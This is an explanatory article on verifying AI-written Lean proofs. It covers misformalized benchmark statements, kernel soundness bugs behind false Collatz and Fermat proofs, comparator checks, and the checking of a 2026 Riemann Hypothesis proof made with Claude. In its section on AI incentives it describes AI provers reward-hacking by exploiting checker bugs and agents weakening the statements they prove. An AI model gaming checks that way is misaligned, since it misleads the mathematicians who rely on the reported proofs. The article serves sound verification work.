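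An audit of 100 statements from one of those releases found at least 14 that didn't match their sources. Seven differed slightly but were still valid problems and no easier, four were impossible to prove, and three were weaker than intended. The three weaker ones are the most worrying for someone who relies on a finished proof, because a proof of one would establish less than it appeared to. Half of the sample were tests, textbook results and other supporting statements, so the audit is weak evidence of how often the research problems are misstated. But a reader who learns that an AI system has proved a statement from the collection should check which version the system used and whether anyone has corrected the statement since.

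### The Annals Challenge

Buzzard has also led a project much closer to the original idea of a formal abstract, because it starts from published papers. He announced it in August 2026 in *The Annals Challenge*, a post on his blog Xena. His team of postdoctoral researchers wrote Lean statements of 50 theorems published in the 2020s in the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

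The team has formalized the statements of around 20% of the papers that the journal has published since 2020. Buzzard challenged others to raise that figure, but he expects it to be very hard to get anywhere near 100%. For example, a paper's main theorem might mention the Fukaya category of a symplectic manifold, an elaborate construction from modern geometry that someone would have to define in Lean before stating the theorem. Renaissance Philanthropy, the charity funding the work, says in *A Dataset of Modern Formalized Theorem Statements* that the aim is to cover hundreds of theorems from top journals.

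The team built many new definitions and got them merged into Mathlib, so those definitions have passed Mathlib's review, and anyone who finds a mistake in one can correct it there. It is less clear who outside the team has checked the 50 statements, or how the team will handle corrections to them. Ilin (2025) started a forum discussion of the project the previous December, *a-dataset-of-modern-formalized-theorem-statements*, in which another participant asked how the project would handle definitions that several papers share. Buzzard replied that it was too early to talk about that.

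Putting the definitions into Mathlib is slow, but it deals with the old objection better than a separate database could, because other people will use the definitions in unrelated proofs and may notice errors.

### A workshop's problem list

The American Institute of Mathematics hosts a smaller collection, a single Lean file of problems from a 2026 workshop, mostly in number theory. Of its 62 problems, 32 have Lean statements and 30 are marked "not formalized". Some of those 30, such as the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture about elliptic curves, are hard to state in Lean because they need a lot of background. Others are too imprecise to state formally, such as a request for regions where the Riemann zeta function is likely to be large.

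The file doesn't name any reviewers or explain how to report mistakes, and it contains at least two. Problem 25 is to bound the number of ways to write n as xyz + x + y + z, using some constant C. The Lean version begins `∃ C > C`, which requires a number greater than itself. The author presumably meant `C > 0`. The statement is false whatever follows, but Lean accepts it because `sorry` stands in for the proof.

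Problem 54 concerns the second Euclid–Mullin sequence, which starts with 2. To get the next term, one multiplies all the terms so far, adds 1 and takes the largest prime factor, which gives 2, 3, 7, 43, 139 and so on. The Lean definition adds 1 twice, once on each side of the product:

```
| n + 1 => maxPrimeFactor (1 + ∏ i : Fin (n + 1), euclidMullin i + 1)
```

This produces 2, 2, 3, 7, 43, 139 and so on. The sequence is correct after the extra 2, because the additional factor of 2 in the product and the additional 1 together leave the largest prime factor unchanged. The problem is to show that infinitely many primes never appear in the sequence. Both sequences contain the same primes, so the Lean statement is still equivalent to the intended one.

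A proof tests only the features of a definition that the proof depends on, so a complete proof of this theorem would not reveal the mistake, although a one-line test that the second term is 3 would. If somebody later reused the definition for a theorem about the hundredth term, that theorem would be about the wrong number.

### How much checking a collection saves

A collection saves the most work when many people want to prove the same well-known statement. If a statement takes three hours to check and 100 readers want to rely on a proof of it, they would need 300 hours to check it separately. If the collection has a vetted version, they need only the original three hours, plus a quick automatic check that the proof matches that version. It also helps if the statement is older than the proof. An AI agent that writes its own statement can make the problem easier, deliberately or not, but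 it can't change a statement that other people published a year earlier.

The drawback is that a mistake in the statement affects everyone who uses it. Kim Morrison, for example, trusted the faulty version of Erdős Problem 707 because it was already in Formal Conjectures. Readers need to know who checked an entry and what tests it has passed, not just that it appears in a collection.

A collection helps less with results that nobody had posed as problems in advance. People could state the Hopf problem before anyone solved it, but they couldn't have stated most of the theorems in OpenAI's 722 papers beforehand, unless those theorems answered questions someone had already published. Shared definitions still help with such results, because a reviewer may then need to check only the new statement.

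Even stating a theorem formally depends on having the definitions. The developers of Lean mostly chose problems for their benchmark, Lean's *Problems*, that could be stated with existing Mathlib definitions. Buzzard argues in *Accelerating mathematics* that the lack of many modern definitions is holding the whole area back. He expects defining an automorphic representation, a central object in the Langlands program, to be an extremely long project.

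Those are at least established concepts, so a reviewer can compare the Lean definition with textbooks and with what specialists mean by the word. New concepts can't be vetted before they are invented, but when a mathematician introduces one in a paper, reviewers can read the explanation and ask the author what it was for. If an AI agent states its main theorem using a concept it invented, there may be no established meaning to compare the code with. Reviewers would have to work out what the definition describes, try it on examples, and decide whether a theorem about it is worth having.

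## Whether the checking software needs checking

A reviewer who compares a formal statement with its intended meaning assumes the theorem has been proved. If the kernel has a bug, a correctly formalized statement can pass the check and still be false. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean file that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel and an independent checker both accepted the proof, but it was invalid.

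People who want to read only the final statement usually trust the kernel because it is widely used and tiny compared with the proofs it checks. Skeptics reply that it is still a program, and that AI systems have become good at finding bugs in programs. How much this should worry a reader depends on which checks someone has run and whether they could all fail in the same way.

### From the check mark to a replay

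Lean's tactics are metaprograms, meaning code that runs while Lean processes a file. A metaprogram can write to the user's disk or change how Lean interprets the rest of the file. The check mark and `#print axioms` both depend on the Lean session in which that code runs. They work well for honest authors, but hostile code can interfere with their results.

The next check in The Lean Language Reference is a program called lean4checker. When Lean builds a project, it saves the definitions and proofs in compiled files. lean4checker reads those files in a separate process and rechecks the proofs with the kernel. This exposes any theorem that a metaprogram added to Lean's records without a kernel check. It also guards against bugs in how Lean tracks what the kernel has accepted, for example when it checks several proofs at once.

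A replay can't check whether a statement means what it appears to mean. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) gives an example in which a file makes the plus sign on the natural numbers stand for multiplication. The kernel then correctly accepts a proof of `1 + 0 = 0`, because the statement now means 1 × 0 = 0. The file builds, lean4checker and the axiom list show nothing wrong, and Lean prints the theorem as `1 + 0 = 0`.

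| Check | What it adds | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Check mark in the editor | Catches unfinished proofs and honest bugs in tactics | A `sorry` in an earlier theorem, or a false axiom |
| List of axioms | Reveals the assumptions behind the theorem | A theorem that never went through the kernel |
| Replay with lean4checker | Sends the stored proofs through the kernel again | Misleading notation, or maliciously altered compiled files |
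| Comparator with an independent checker | Compares the theorem with a trusted statement and contains hostile code | A wrong target statement, an escape from the sandbox, or a bug in every checker used |

According to the manual, the last level is necessary only in high-risk cases, such as proof marketplaces, competitions with large rewards and unaligned AI. Anyone who relies on one of the recent million-line proofs by AI systems also has good reason to check at that level.

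### How a comparator works

A comparator needs two files. In the first, the challenge, a person writes the intended theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The second, the solution, comes from whoever claims to have proved it, and contains the same theorem with a proof. The user also lists the axioms that the proof may use, normally Lean's three standard ones. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's documentation, it then works as follows:

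1. It builds each file in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the code can change on the computer.
2. It exports the results as plain data, which can't run any code.
3. It confirms that the theorem is the same in both files, along with every declaration that the statement uses.
4. It confirms that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
5. It sends the exported proof through Lean's kernel and, if the user asks for it, through an independent one.

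If the challenge stated `1 + 0 = 0` with ordinary addition, Rute's theorem would fail at the third step, because the plus sign in the solution refers to a different operation.

The documentation warns users not to compile the solution before running the tool, because hostile code could alter the challenge file. Someone who downloads an AI-written project and builds it before running a comparator loses some of the protection.

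A comparator can also accept a useless answer if the challenge leaves a definition for the solver to fill in. Suppose a challenge asks for a proposition P and a proof that the Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly when P is. The intended P is simply "true" or "false", which would settle the question, but a solver can define P as the Riemann Hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. According to the documentation, another verifier, possibly a person, must always check solutions of this kind.

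People therefore still have to write the challenge file, or at least read it and everything it imports. Lean's public leaderboard for AI formalization divides the work this way. A comparator judges solutions automatically, while new problems get a careful review before they join the benchmark. An AI system shouldn't generate the challenge from its own code, because any mistake in that code would then be in the challenge too.

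### Independent kernels

Running a second kernel helps if the two are unlikely to have the same bug. Nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, is the second kernel that comparator supports. Another is lean4lean, written in Lean. Carneiro (2024) reported in *Lean4Lean* that this kernel could check all of Mathlib and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official C++ kernel. But its code for inductive types (types that users define by listing the ways to build their elements) is a port of the official code, so a mistake in the original can carry over.

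Lean Kernel Arena, a public test site, runs checkers on proofs known to be valid or invalid. In February 2026, Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO counted five checkers there. By late November the site had 36 entries, some of them variants of the same program. The official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean each rejected all 97 invalid proofs, but lean4lean also rejected seven of the 150 valid ones.

Writing another kernel is now easy enough for an AI agent to do. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes one written entirely by Claude Code in a new programming language called Vow. The description calls it "sound-by-construction on what it accepts", but it accepted two of the invalid proofs. A user who adds kernels for extra assurance should look at their test results first, though even a perfect score covers only the mistakes that somebody has thought to test.

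### Checkers with correctness proofs

A stronger safeguard is a proof that the checker itself never accepts an invalid proof. CakeML, a project that builds verified software, provides such proofs down to the level of machine code. According to CakeML's *Verified Proof Checking*, they cover the rules of the logic, the checker's optimizations, and the compiler that translates its source code. Kumar, who published the false Collatz proof, helped develop Candle, a theorem prover that came out of this work. Candle uses higher-order logic, which differs from Lean's logic, so it isn't a replacement for Lean's kernel.

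Carneiro and others are working toward a comparable proof for lean4lean. Inductive types are among the last parts they have to cover, especially nested ones, in which the type being defined appears inside another type. A tree defined as a list of smaller trees is one example.

A checker can be correct in this sense without handling every valid proof, because it may decline the ones it doesn't support. Con-leche, written in Lean, and con-ron, written in Rust, both do this and lose little coverage. In the arena, each declined three invalid proofs and six valid ones and gave no wrong answers. Both checked all of Mathlib, con-leche in 17 minutes of processor time and con-ron in under 10. The official kernel took 34 minutes.

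Even a checker that has been proved correct needs some human checking. The theorem that a program accepts only valid Lean proofs is another formal statement, and someone has to confirm that its description of Lean's rules is right. The rules also have to be consistent. Logicians have shown that they are if standard set theory, together with an assumption about very large infinite sets, is consistent. But experts have only one such theorem statement to study, and everyone who uses the checker benefits.

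### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Kumar published a "disproof", produced with AI assistance, that contained no `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof.

In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the forum user skybrian quotes the Lean developers' account of a fault in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. To process such a type, the kernel generates a simpler auxiliary type. If the original type's data didn't use one of its parameters, the auxiliary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. An invalid expression there could lead the kernel to accept a proof of `False`, a proposition from which every other statement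 follows.

The kernel normally catches the elaborator's mistakes, but this bug was in the kernel. Nobody could have triggered it by writing the definition in the ordinary way, because the elaborator checks such parameters. Kumar's file bypassed that check by using a metaprogram to send the definition straight to the kernel.

Comparator did not protect against the bug in Lean's official kernel when it used only that kernel. Lean4lean had the same bug because of its ported code. Nanoda did not, but the proof also exploited an unrelated bug in an earlier version of nanoda, which its developers had fixed a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

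On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix an hour later and released it the same day. Their release note, *Lean 4.32.2* (The Lean Language Reference, 2026), advises people who have to deal with malicious proofs to update nanoda as well. An independent kernel would have caught the false proof, but only if the user had kept it up to date.

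The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), released six days earlier, fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. That bug did not affect comparator. In August, The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) listed 12 changes to make the kernel sounder or more robust. Two of them, including the Collatz fix, repaired bugs that could have let a false proof through comparator when it ran without an independent kernel. Machine Logic's blog post *Why is it all in the kernel?* notes that people have also found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants.

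### The false Fermat proof

The fault that the security company Trail of Bits published in September was outside the kernel. Lean can check a calculation by having the kernel work it out from the definitions, which is slow, or by running compiled code and adding the answer as an axiom, which is called native evaluation. If the compiled code gives a different answer from the definitions, the two results contradict each other, and any statement can be proved from the contradiction.

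Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes such a disagreement in a function that extracts part of a string. For an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. The company found this while experimenting with code review using GPT-5.6. It used the contradiction to write a very short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean's editor showed check marks beside it.

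The next check in the manual, `#print axioms`, exposed it by listing a fourth axiom beside the three standard ones. The extra axiom recorded the result of the compiled calculation. A comparator that permitted only the standard axioms would have rejected the proof because of it. The Lean team merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report, and a contributor removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

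Some authors use native evaluation because a calculation would take the kernel too long. The axiom this adds doesn't make a proof wrong, but the reader has to trust the compiler and every piece of fast code that stands in for a definition. Since version 4.29, Lean has added a separate axiom for each such calculation, so a reader can at least count them.

### When AI systems have a reason to find the bugs

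Developers commonly train AI systems to write proofs using reinforcement learning, which rewards the system whenever the checker accepts a proof. If the checker has a bug, exploiting it gets the same reward as a real proof, so training reinforces the behavior. The danger is greatest when a statement is false or very hard to prove, because exploiting a bug may be the only way to get a proof accepted. Provers already find faulty statements in collections of open problems for a similar reason.

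*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* records a $256 bet between two specialists, Max and Thomas. Max wins if, within a year, someone posts a flawed AI-generated proof that passes comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to discover. He argues that reinforcement learning consistently produces systems that cheat, and sees no reason for Lean to be an exception. OpenAI has reported soundness bugs to Lean's developers, and Max wonders whether its models found some of them by cheating during training.

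Thomas, who writes and reviews metaprograms at the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he is betting that people will notice quickly. The tricks that get past Lean tend to be fragile and to need unusual commands, which a text search can often find. For example, when he wrote out the invalid definition from the Collatz file as ordinary source code, Lean reported an error. Investigators can also study an exported proof without running any of the attacker's code. He worries most about huge files, where a small trick is much harder to find.

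The events of 2026 support parts of both arguments. AI systems helped find all three faults whose discovery this section describes, so such faults have probably become more likely to matter. But the people who found the faults reported them, and the developers had repaired the two kernel bugs by the end of July. These cases provide little evidence about what would happen if a system concealed an exploit, particularly if it used the exploit on an obscure lemma rather than a famous conjecture that dozens of experts will examine.

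Once developers fix a kernel bug, anyone can rerun old proofs through the corrected kernel, and any that depended on the bug will fail. The fastest checker in the arena processes Mathlib in about a minute of processor time, so such reruns can be routine. They won't reveal a misformalization, however, such as a definition that counts 1 as a prime. The terms of the wager reflect this difference, since Max can also win with a proof whose statement is subtly wrong, and Thomas concedes that his analysis does little to address that case.

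Checking the software still takes specialized human work, but that work doesn't grow with the number of theorems. Experts have to audit the kernels, the comparator and the sandbox, and do so again when the code changes. Someone who wants to rely on a theorem has to choose checks that suit its source. For a colleague's honest proof, the check mark and the list of axioms are usually enough. For a long proof from an AI system, a careful reader would run a comparator with current versions of two kernels that don't share code, and permit only the standard axioms unless they have a good reason to allow another.

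## What people checked in the Riemann Hypothesis proof of 2026

Mathematicians and Lean developers ran checks of this kind on Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within two days of its release. Alpöge published the proof on November 20, 2026, as a four-page note and a Lean library. He developed it with an internal version of Claude, according to International Business Times. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) gives the library's size as 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. Alpöge said he began serious work on October 6 and finished the argument on November 16.

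He published no conventional paper and had no readable version of the proof to offer. In his note, he wrote that a full written version would exceed 250,000 pages, a figure he later called a joke. He also accepted criticism of the code. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," he wrote, as quoted by Business Standard.

In a footnote, he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts of the argument Claude had worked out and that his description of them might make no sense. So he couldn't fully vouch for the proof by explaining it, as mathematicians traditionally do. In *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Hindustan Times expected reviewers to need weeks to check the stated theorem and look for unfinished steps and extra assumptions. The Lean and Mathlib communities announced the next day that the statement and the proof were correct.

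### Mathlib's statement, clause by clause

Alpöge's library proves a proposition that Mathlib already contained:

```
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0) (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1),
    s.re = 1 / 2
```

The symbol ℂ stands for the complex numbers, ¬ means "not", and an underscore marks a hypothesis with no name. In English, if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2.

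The clause with `n` excludes the trivial zeros. Because n starts at 0, −2(n + 1) runs through all the negative even numbers. The zeta function is 0 at each of them, and none has real part 1/2, so the proposition would be false without this clause.

A clause that excluded too much would be more dangerous. If the definition had `n : ℂ` instead of `n : ℕ`, the clause would exclude every point, because every complex number s equals −2(n + 1) when n = −s/2 − 1. The proposition would then be trivially true, and the kernel would accept a proof a few lines long, so a reader has to check the type of n.

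The conclusion contains the fraction 1/2, and Lean's defaults can round a fraction down, as they did when they turned 3/2 into 1. Here Lean treats 1/2 as an ordinary fraction, because the other side of the equation is `s.re`, the real part of s, which is a real number, and both sides must have the same type.

Mathematicians also state the hypothesis in terms of the zeros whose real part lies between 0 and 1. The American Institute of Mathematics does this in its problem list, in the English comment above Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`. The comment and the code agree because of a classical theorem that all the other zeros are trivial, and a reviewer who compares the two has to know this theorem.

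### From `riemannZeta` to the foundations

A reader can check most of this from the page itself, but has to look up which function `riemannZeta` is. When the real part of s is greater than 1, the zeta function is the sum of a series:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

The series for the zeta function converges only where the real part is greater than 1, and the function has no zeros there. Lean gives the value 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't converge, so a definition that used only the series would make every number with real part 1 or less a zero, and the hypothesis would be false.

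Mathlib therefore takes a longer route:

1. `riemannZeta` is a special case of a more general function, a version of the Hurwitz zeta function.
2. In this case, the function is a "completed" zeta function divided by π^(−s/2) Γ(s/2). The gamma function, Γ, extends factorials to complex numbers. Mathlib sets the value at s = 0 separately, to −1/2.
3. The completed function comes from an integral involving the sum of e^(−πn²x) over all integers n. Its formula includes two subtracted fractions, 1/s and 1/(1 − s).
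4. The integral, the exponential function and π rest on Mathlib's real and complex numbers, which rest in turn on the rationals and the natural numbers.

This approach goes back to Riemann's 1859 paper, but it looks nothing like the series, and it relies on junk values. The gamma function is infinite at −1, but Mathlib gives it the value 0 there. To find ζ(−2), Lean therefore divides by 0, which it defines to give 0. This is the correct value, and the same happens at every other trivial zero. At s = 0 the division would also give 0, but the true value is −1/2, so Mathlib sets it separately.

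A reader who distrusts this construction can skip it and read two theorems from Mathlib instead:

```
theorem zeta_eq_tsum_one_div_nat_cpow {s : ℂ} (hs : 1 < re s) :
    riemannZeta s = ∑' n : ℕ, 1 / (n : ℂ) ^ s

theorem differentiableAt_riemannZeta {s : ℂ} (hs' : s ≠ 1) :
    DifferentiableAt ℂ riemannZeta s
```

By the first theorem, `riemannZeta` equals the series whenever the real part of s is greater than 1. (The sum starts at n = 0, but Lean takes that term, 1/0, to be 0.) By the second, the function is differentiable at every complex number except 1. By a standard theorem of complex analysis, only one function has both properties, apart from its value at 1. So anyone who understands the first two theorems knows that Mathlib's function is the usual zeta function everywhere except at 1, however Mathlib defines it.

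People have also used these definitions to prove other results. Loeffler and Stoll report a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which implies, for example, that infinitely many primes end in 7. The proof relies on the zeta function and related functions, so a serious mistake in their definitions would probably have prevented it.

### The value at 1

At s = 1 the series becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit. Mathlib's junk value there is about −0.98, because the completed zeta function contains the fraction 1/(1 − s) and Lean takes 1/0 to be 0. The part that should be infinite disappears, which leaves (γ − log 4π)/2. Lean then divides this by π^(−1/2) Γ(1/2), which equals 1, so the value doesn't change.

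Mathlib's value for the zeta function at `s = 1` isn't 0, so the clause `s ≠ 1` currently changes nothing. It is still a useful safeguard, because someone could rewrite the construction and change that value. With the clause, the proposition means the same thing whatever the value is, and a reader doesn't have to work it out.

### Two days of checks

The Lean and Mathlib communities issued their joint statement at 13:55 on November 21, according to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*. They reported checking that the problem was stated correctly, the code compiled, the theorem it proved was the expected one, and the proof was valid. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a more detailed log, which he updated at 16:10 UTC on November 22.

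People first had to obtain the files and build them. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* reported that an independent project confirmed on the day of the release that its copy matched Alpöge's. Dozens of people then recompiled the library without finding errors, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

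Sutherland's log also records an independent rebuild on a machine with no network connection. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that the rebuild reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of the exported proof exactly. The independent checkers read this export, so the match is good evidence that they checked what Alpöge's files produce and that nobody had altered the data on one machine.

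Sutherland also inspected the axioms and found that the library's five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard ones. None of the five therefore assumes the Riemann Hypothesis as an axiom or relies on a step left unproved with `sorry`.

Four kernels then checked the proof. Lean's official kernel accepted each of the 175,187 modules separately. Nanoda accepted the full export in 27 minutes and 42 seconds, and con-leche did so in 3 minutes and 15 seconds. These are probably elapsed times on a machine with many processors, because con-leche needs 17 minutes of processor time for Mathlib alone. Lean4lean stopped on five modules when it reached a limit on computation steps, then accepted them when Sutherland reran it with a higher limit.

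The joint statement, as Mint quotes it, also lists con-ron. ENTER.CO says nanoda has a correctness proof like those for con-leche and con-ron, but the joint statement doesn't say nanoda has one.

When Sutherland updated his log on November 22, an end-to-end check and a recheck of the complete export with the official kernel had not finished. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that none of the completed checks had found a problem.

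Agreement between checkers was especially valuable here because most mathematicians already expected the Riemann Hypothesis to be true, so the conclusion of a fake proof would not have made them suspicious. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* notes that Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian had confirmed by computer that trillions of zeros lie on the critical line. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture, by contrast, would surprise most mathematicians.

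The verification programs checked the proof, but they could not check that the formal statement matched the Riemann Hypothesis. If Mathlib's definition had contained `n : ℂ`, the result would have been worthless even though every kernel worked correctly. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* claims that the proof could be wrong only if all the verification programs had unnoticed bugs at the same time, which is nearly right about the proof but overlooks possible errors in the statement.

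### Matching the five theorems and deriving equivalents

Two independent comparison tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem has the same statement as Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis`. This ruled out the possibility that the library had redefined the zeta function or some notation. Sutherland's log records the same kind of comparison for all five main theorems, each against a separately specified target statement.

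Sutherland then tested whether the proof could be used to derive other propositions known to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis. HeadTopics describes this check as separate from the comparison with Mathlib.

An equivalent found by Jeffrey Lagarias shows why such a check is useful. Let σ(n) be the sum of the divisors of n, and let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The Riemann Hypothesis is true exactly when

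σ(n) ≤ H + eᴴ log H

for every whole number n from 1 upwards. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.3. The inequality doesn't mention complex numbers or the zeta function. If someone derives it in Lean from Alpöge's theorem, a reader can understand the result without knowing how Mathlib defines zeta. A wrong definition of zeta would probably have prevented the derivation.

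The division of labor looked roughly like this:

| Task | Work for machines | Work for people |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding | Compile every module and compare the exports | Obtain the files and set up an isolated machine |
| Axioms | List every axiom behind the five theorems | Decide which axioms are acceptable |
| Independent checking | Recheck every step of the proof | Choose the checkers and investigate the five modules that stopped |
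| Matching statements | Compare each theorem with its target | Make sure that each target means what it should |
| Equivalent forms | Check the derivations | Choose forms that mathematicians recognize |

Most of the human work required knowledge of Lean and computers. People needed number theory mainly to judge the target statements and choose equivalents. Dozens of people recompiled the library, but this added little confidence in the definition of zeta, because recompiling a library doesn't require reading the statements in it.

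The recorded times are for machine checking. The joint statement appeared about a day after the release, so any new reading of Mathlib's definition took at most about a day. Most of the work on the definition had happened long before the release.

### Which generalized hypothesis the checks covered

The communities' certificate concerns the classical Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland's checks covered more, because the five theorems also include versions of the generalized Riemann Hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions.

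These functions come from series like the one for zeta, but with a repeating pattern of coefficients called a Dirichlet character. The length of the pattern is its modulus. One character with modulus 4 gives

L(s) = 1 − 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ − 1/7ˢ + …

When the modulus is 1, every coefficient in the series for a Dirichlet L-function is 1, so the function is the zeta function. Under the generalized hypothesis, the nontrivial zeros of all Dirichlet L-functions lie on the line with real part 1/2. *Гипотеза Римана* reports that the checked theorems cover every modulus and every Dirichlet character.

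Copying Mathlib's clauses and replacing zeta with L would not produce a correct generalized statement. The trivial zeros of the function above are −1, −3, −5 and so on, so the clause about negative even numbers would exclude the wrong points. The modulus-2 character that drops the even terms has the function (1 − 2⁻ˢ)ζ(s), whose first factor is 0 at infinitely many points with real part 0, and the copied clauses would not exclude these zeros. Authors usually avoid both problems by considering only zeros whose real part lies between 0 and 1, or by restricting the characters. A reader who wants to rely on the generalized theorems should therefore read their statements separately.

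The checks did not cover L-functions that come from elliptic curves or from number systems in general, and Alpöge did not claim to have proved those cases. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, thezvi quotes him as expecting to settle the Extended Riemann Hypothesis "with more time".

### Shorter proofs of the same theorems

On November 25, Luke Sernau and his colleagues at Anthropic released two shorter versions of the proof, also produced with Claude. According to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026), one has about 300,000 lines and is meant to be easier to read. The other has about 76,000 lines, excluding comments and blank lines. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the 76,000-line version the next day. Sutherland's checks were also favorable.

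The compact version is roughly 230 times shorter than the original and proves the same results. The kernels had to check the new proof, but nobody had to review the meaning of `RiemannHypothesis` again. This strongly supports the view that the work of reviewing a statement doesn't depend on the length of its proof.

The shorter code also makes it more realistic for people to study the argument. At one line a second, a person could read the code in 21 hours, compared with more than six months for the original. Reading it that fast wouldn't mean understanding it, and Techno-Science points out that a shortened Lean proof is still very different from an argument written for mathematicians.

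### The argument itself

None of these checks required anyone to understand why the hypothesis is true. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the formal proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human yet understood it, ENTER.CO reports. In their joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities said they looked forward to explanations of the proof's new ideas.

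Rubinstein has begun to write a prose account of the Lean proof, with help from Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. The second version, dated November 22, is 265 pages long and incomplete, because several intermediate results still lack proofs that researchers can readily follow. Since AI systems helped to write it, readers will also have to check that the prose matches the Lean proof. A mistake in the prose wouldn't affect the theorem, but it could mislead people about why the theorem holds.

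Mathematicians can use the Riemann Hypothesis in other theorems without waiting for an explanation of the proof. Many published results assume the hypothesis or its generalized version, and the certificate removes that assumption from those that need only the version Alpöge proved.

### The Clay Institute's requirements

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, does not award the prize on the strength of a formal check. Its rules require:

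- publication in a qualifying outlet, normally an internationally recognized, refereed mathematics journal, although the institute's board can accept another form of publication on the recommendation of its scientific advisers;
- a wait of at least two years after publication;
- general acceptance by mathematicians around the world.

The institute can then decide whether to appoint a committee of experts to examine the solution in detail. Even if a qualifying paper had appeared on the day Alpöge released his code, the institute could not have considered a prize before November 2028.

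The Clay Mathematics Institute still listed the Riemann Hypothesis as "Unsolved" on November 22. It later moved the problem to a category called "Active", according to HeadTopics' *クレイ数学研究所、リーマン予想の解決を認め進行中問題へ移行*. That report may be unreliable, because its text contradicts its headline's claim that the institute has recognized the solution, and because it names Michael Atiyah as the author of the proof.

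Martin Bridson, the institute's president, told the BBC that the prize rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", International Business Times reports. The institute had not decided whether Alpöge should receive the prize, and Bridson said any award would come only after formal verification was complete. Someone can therefore be confident in the theorem but unsure about the prize, because the institute also has to decide how its rules apply to a proof that relied so heavily on an AI system.

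### Why the statement was easy to check

Loeffler and Stoll had reported on Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis by March 2025, at least 20 months before Alpöge released his proof. They could not have adapted the statement to suit an argument that didn't yet exist. Mathlib's maintainers had also checked it, and number theorists had built other projects on the same definition of the zeta function.

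Other people had also worked out how to state the hypothesis. DIMACS's *Introduction to Formalization* describes a separate Lean version that states it using the Dirichlet eta function, 1 − 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ − 1/4ˢ + …. This series converges whenever the real part of s is positive, so it covers the region that contains all the nontrivial zeros. According to HeadTopics' *167年の難問「リーマン予想」、40日で「証明」 コンピューターに人間の理解追い付かず*, the risk of a wrong statement was small because many researchers had already worked together to translate it into code.

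The subject also made checking easier, because mathematicians have agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann Hypothesis says and know many equivalent forms that can serve as tests. The Navier–Stokes prize problem, by contrast, has four official versions, and physicists still disagree about what a quantum field theory is.

This case could therefore satisfy people who want experts to review definitions, but only because experts had already reviewed them. The day between release and certification is a poor guide to how long it would take to check a theorem with new definitions. If Alpöge had announced a result about a concept that Claude had invented in October, nanoda might still have accepted the proof in half an hour, but experts would first have had to work out what the concept meant.

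## Whether the same gap appears in proved software

People who review proved software are usually like a mathematician facing a newly invented concept, because somebody wrote the specification just for that program. A specification formally describes what a program should do, typically in two parts. The precondition lists what the program may assume about its input, like a theorem's hypotheses, and the postcondition states what must be true of the output, like the theorem's conclusion. A verifier checks that every permitted input leads to an acceptable output, but it can't check that the two conditions describe the program people wanted.

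### A sorting function that returns nothing

Suppose someone asks an AI system for a function that sorts lists of numbers, with a proof that the result is always in order. This Lean code meets the request:

```
def mySort (xs : List ℕ) : List ℕ := []

theorem mySort_ordered (xs : List ℕ) :
    (mySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The postcondition is that no number in the output is larger than a later one. The function ignores its input and returns the empty list, which has no numbers to be out of order, so the kernel accepts the proof.

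The obvious repair is to require the output to have the same elements as the input, but the exact wording matters. Here are three possible outputs for the input [3, 1, 3]:

| Output | In order | Same length and same set of values | Same elements, counting repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| [] | Yes | No | No |
| [1, 1, 3] | Yes | Yes | No |
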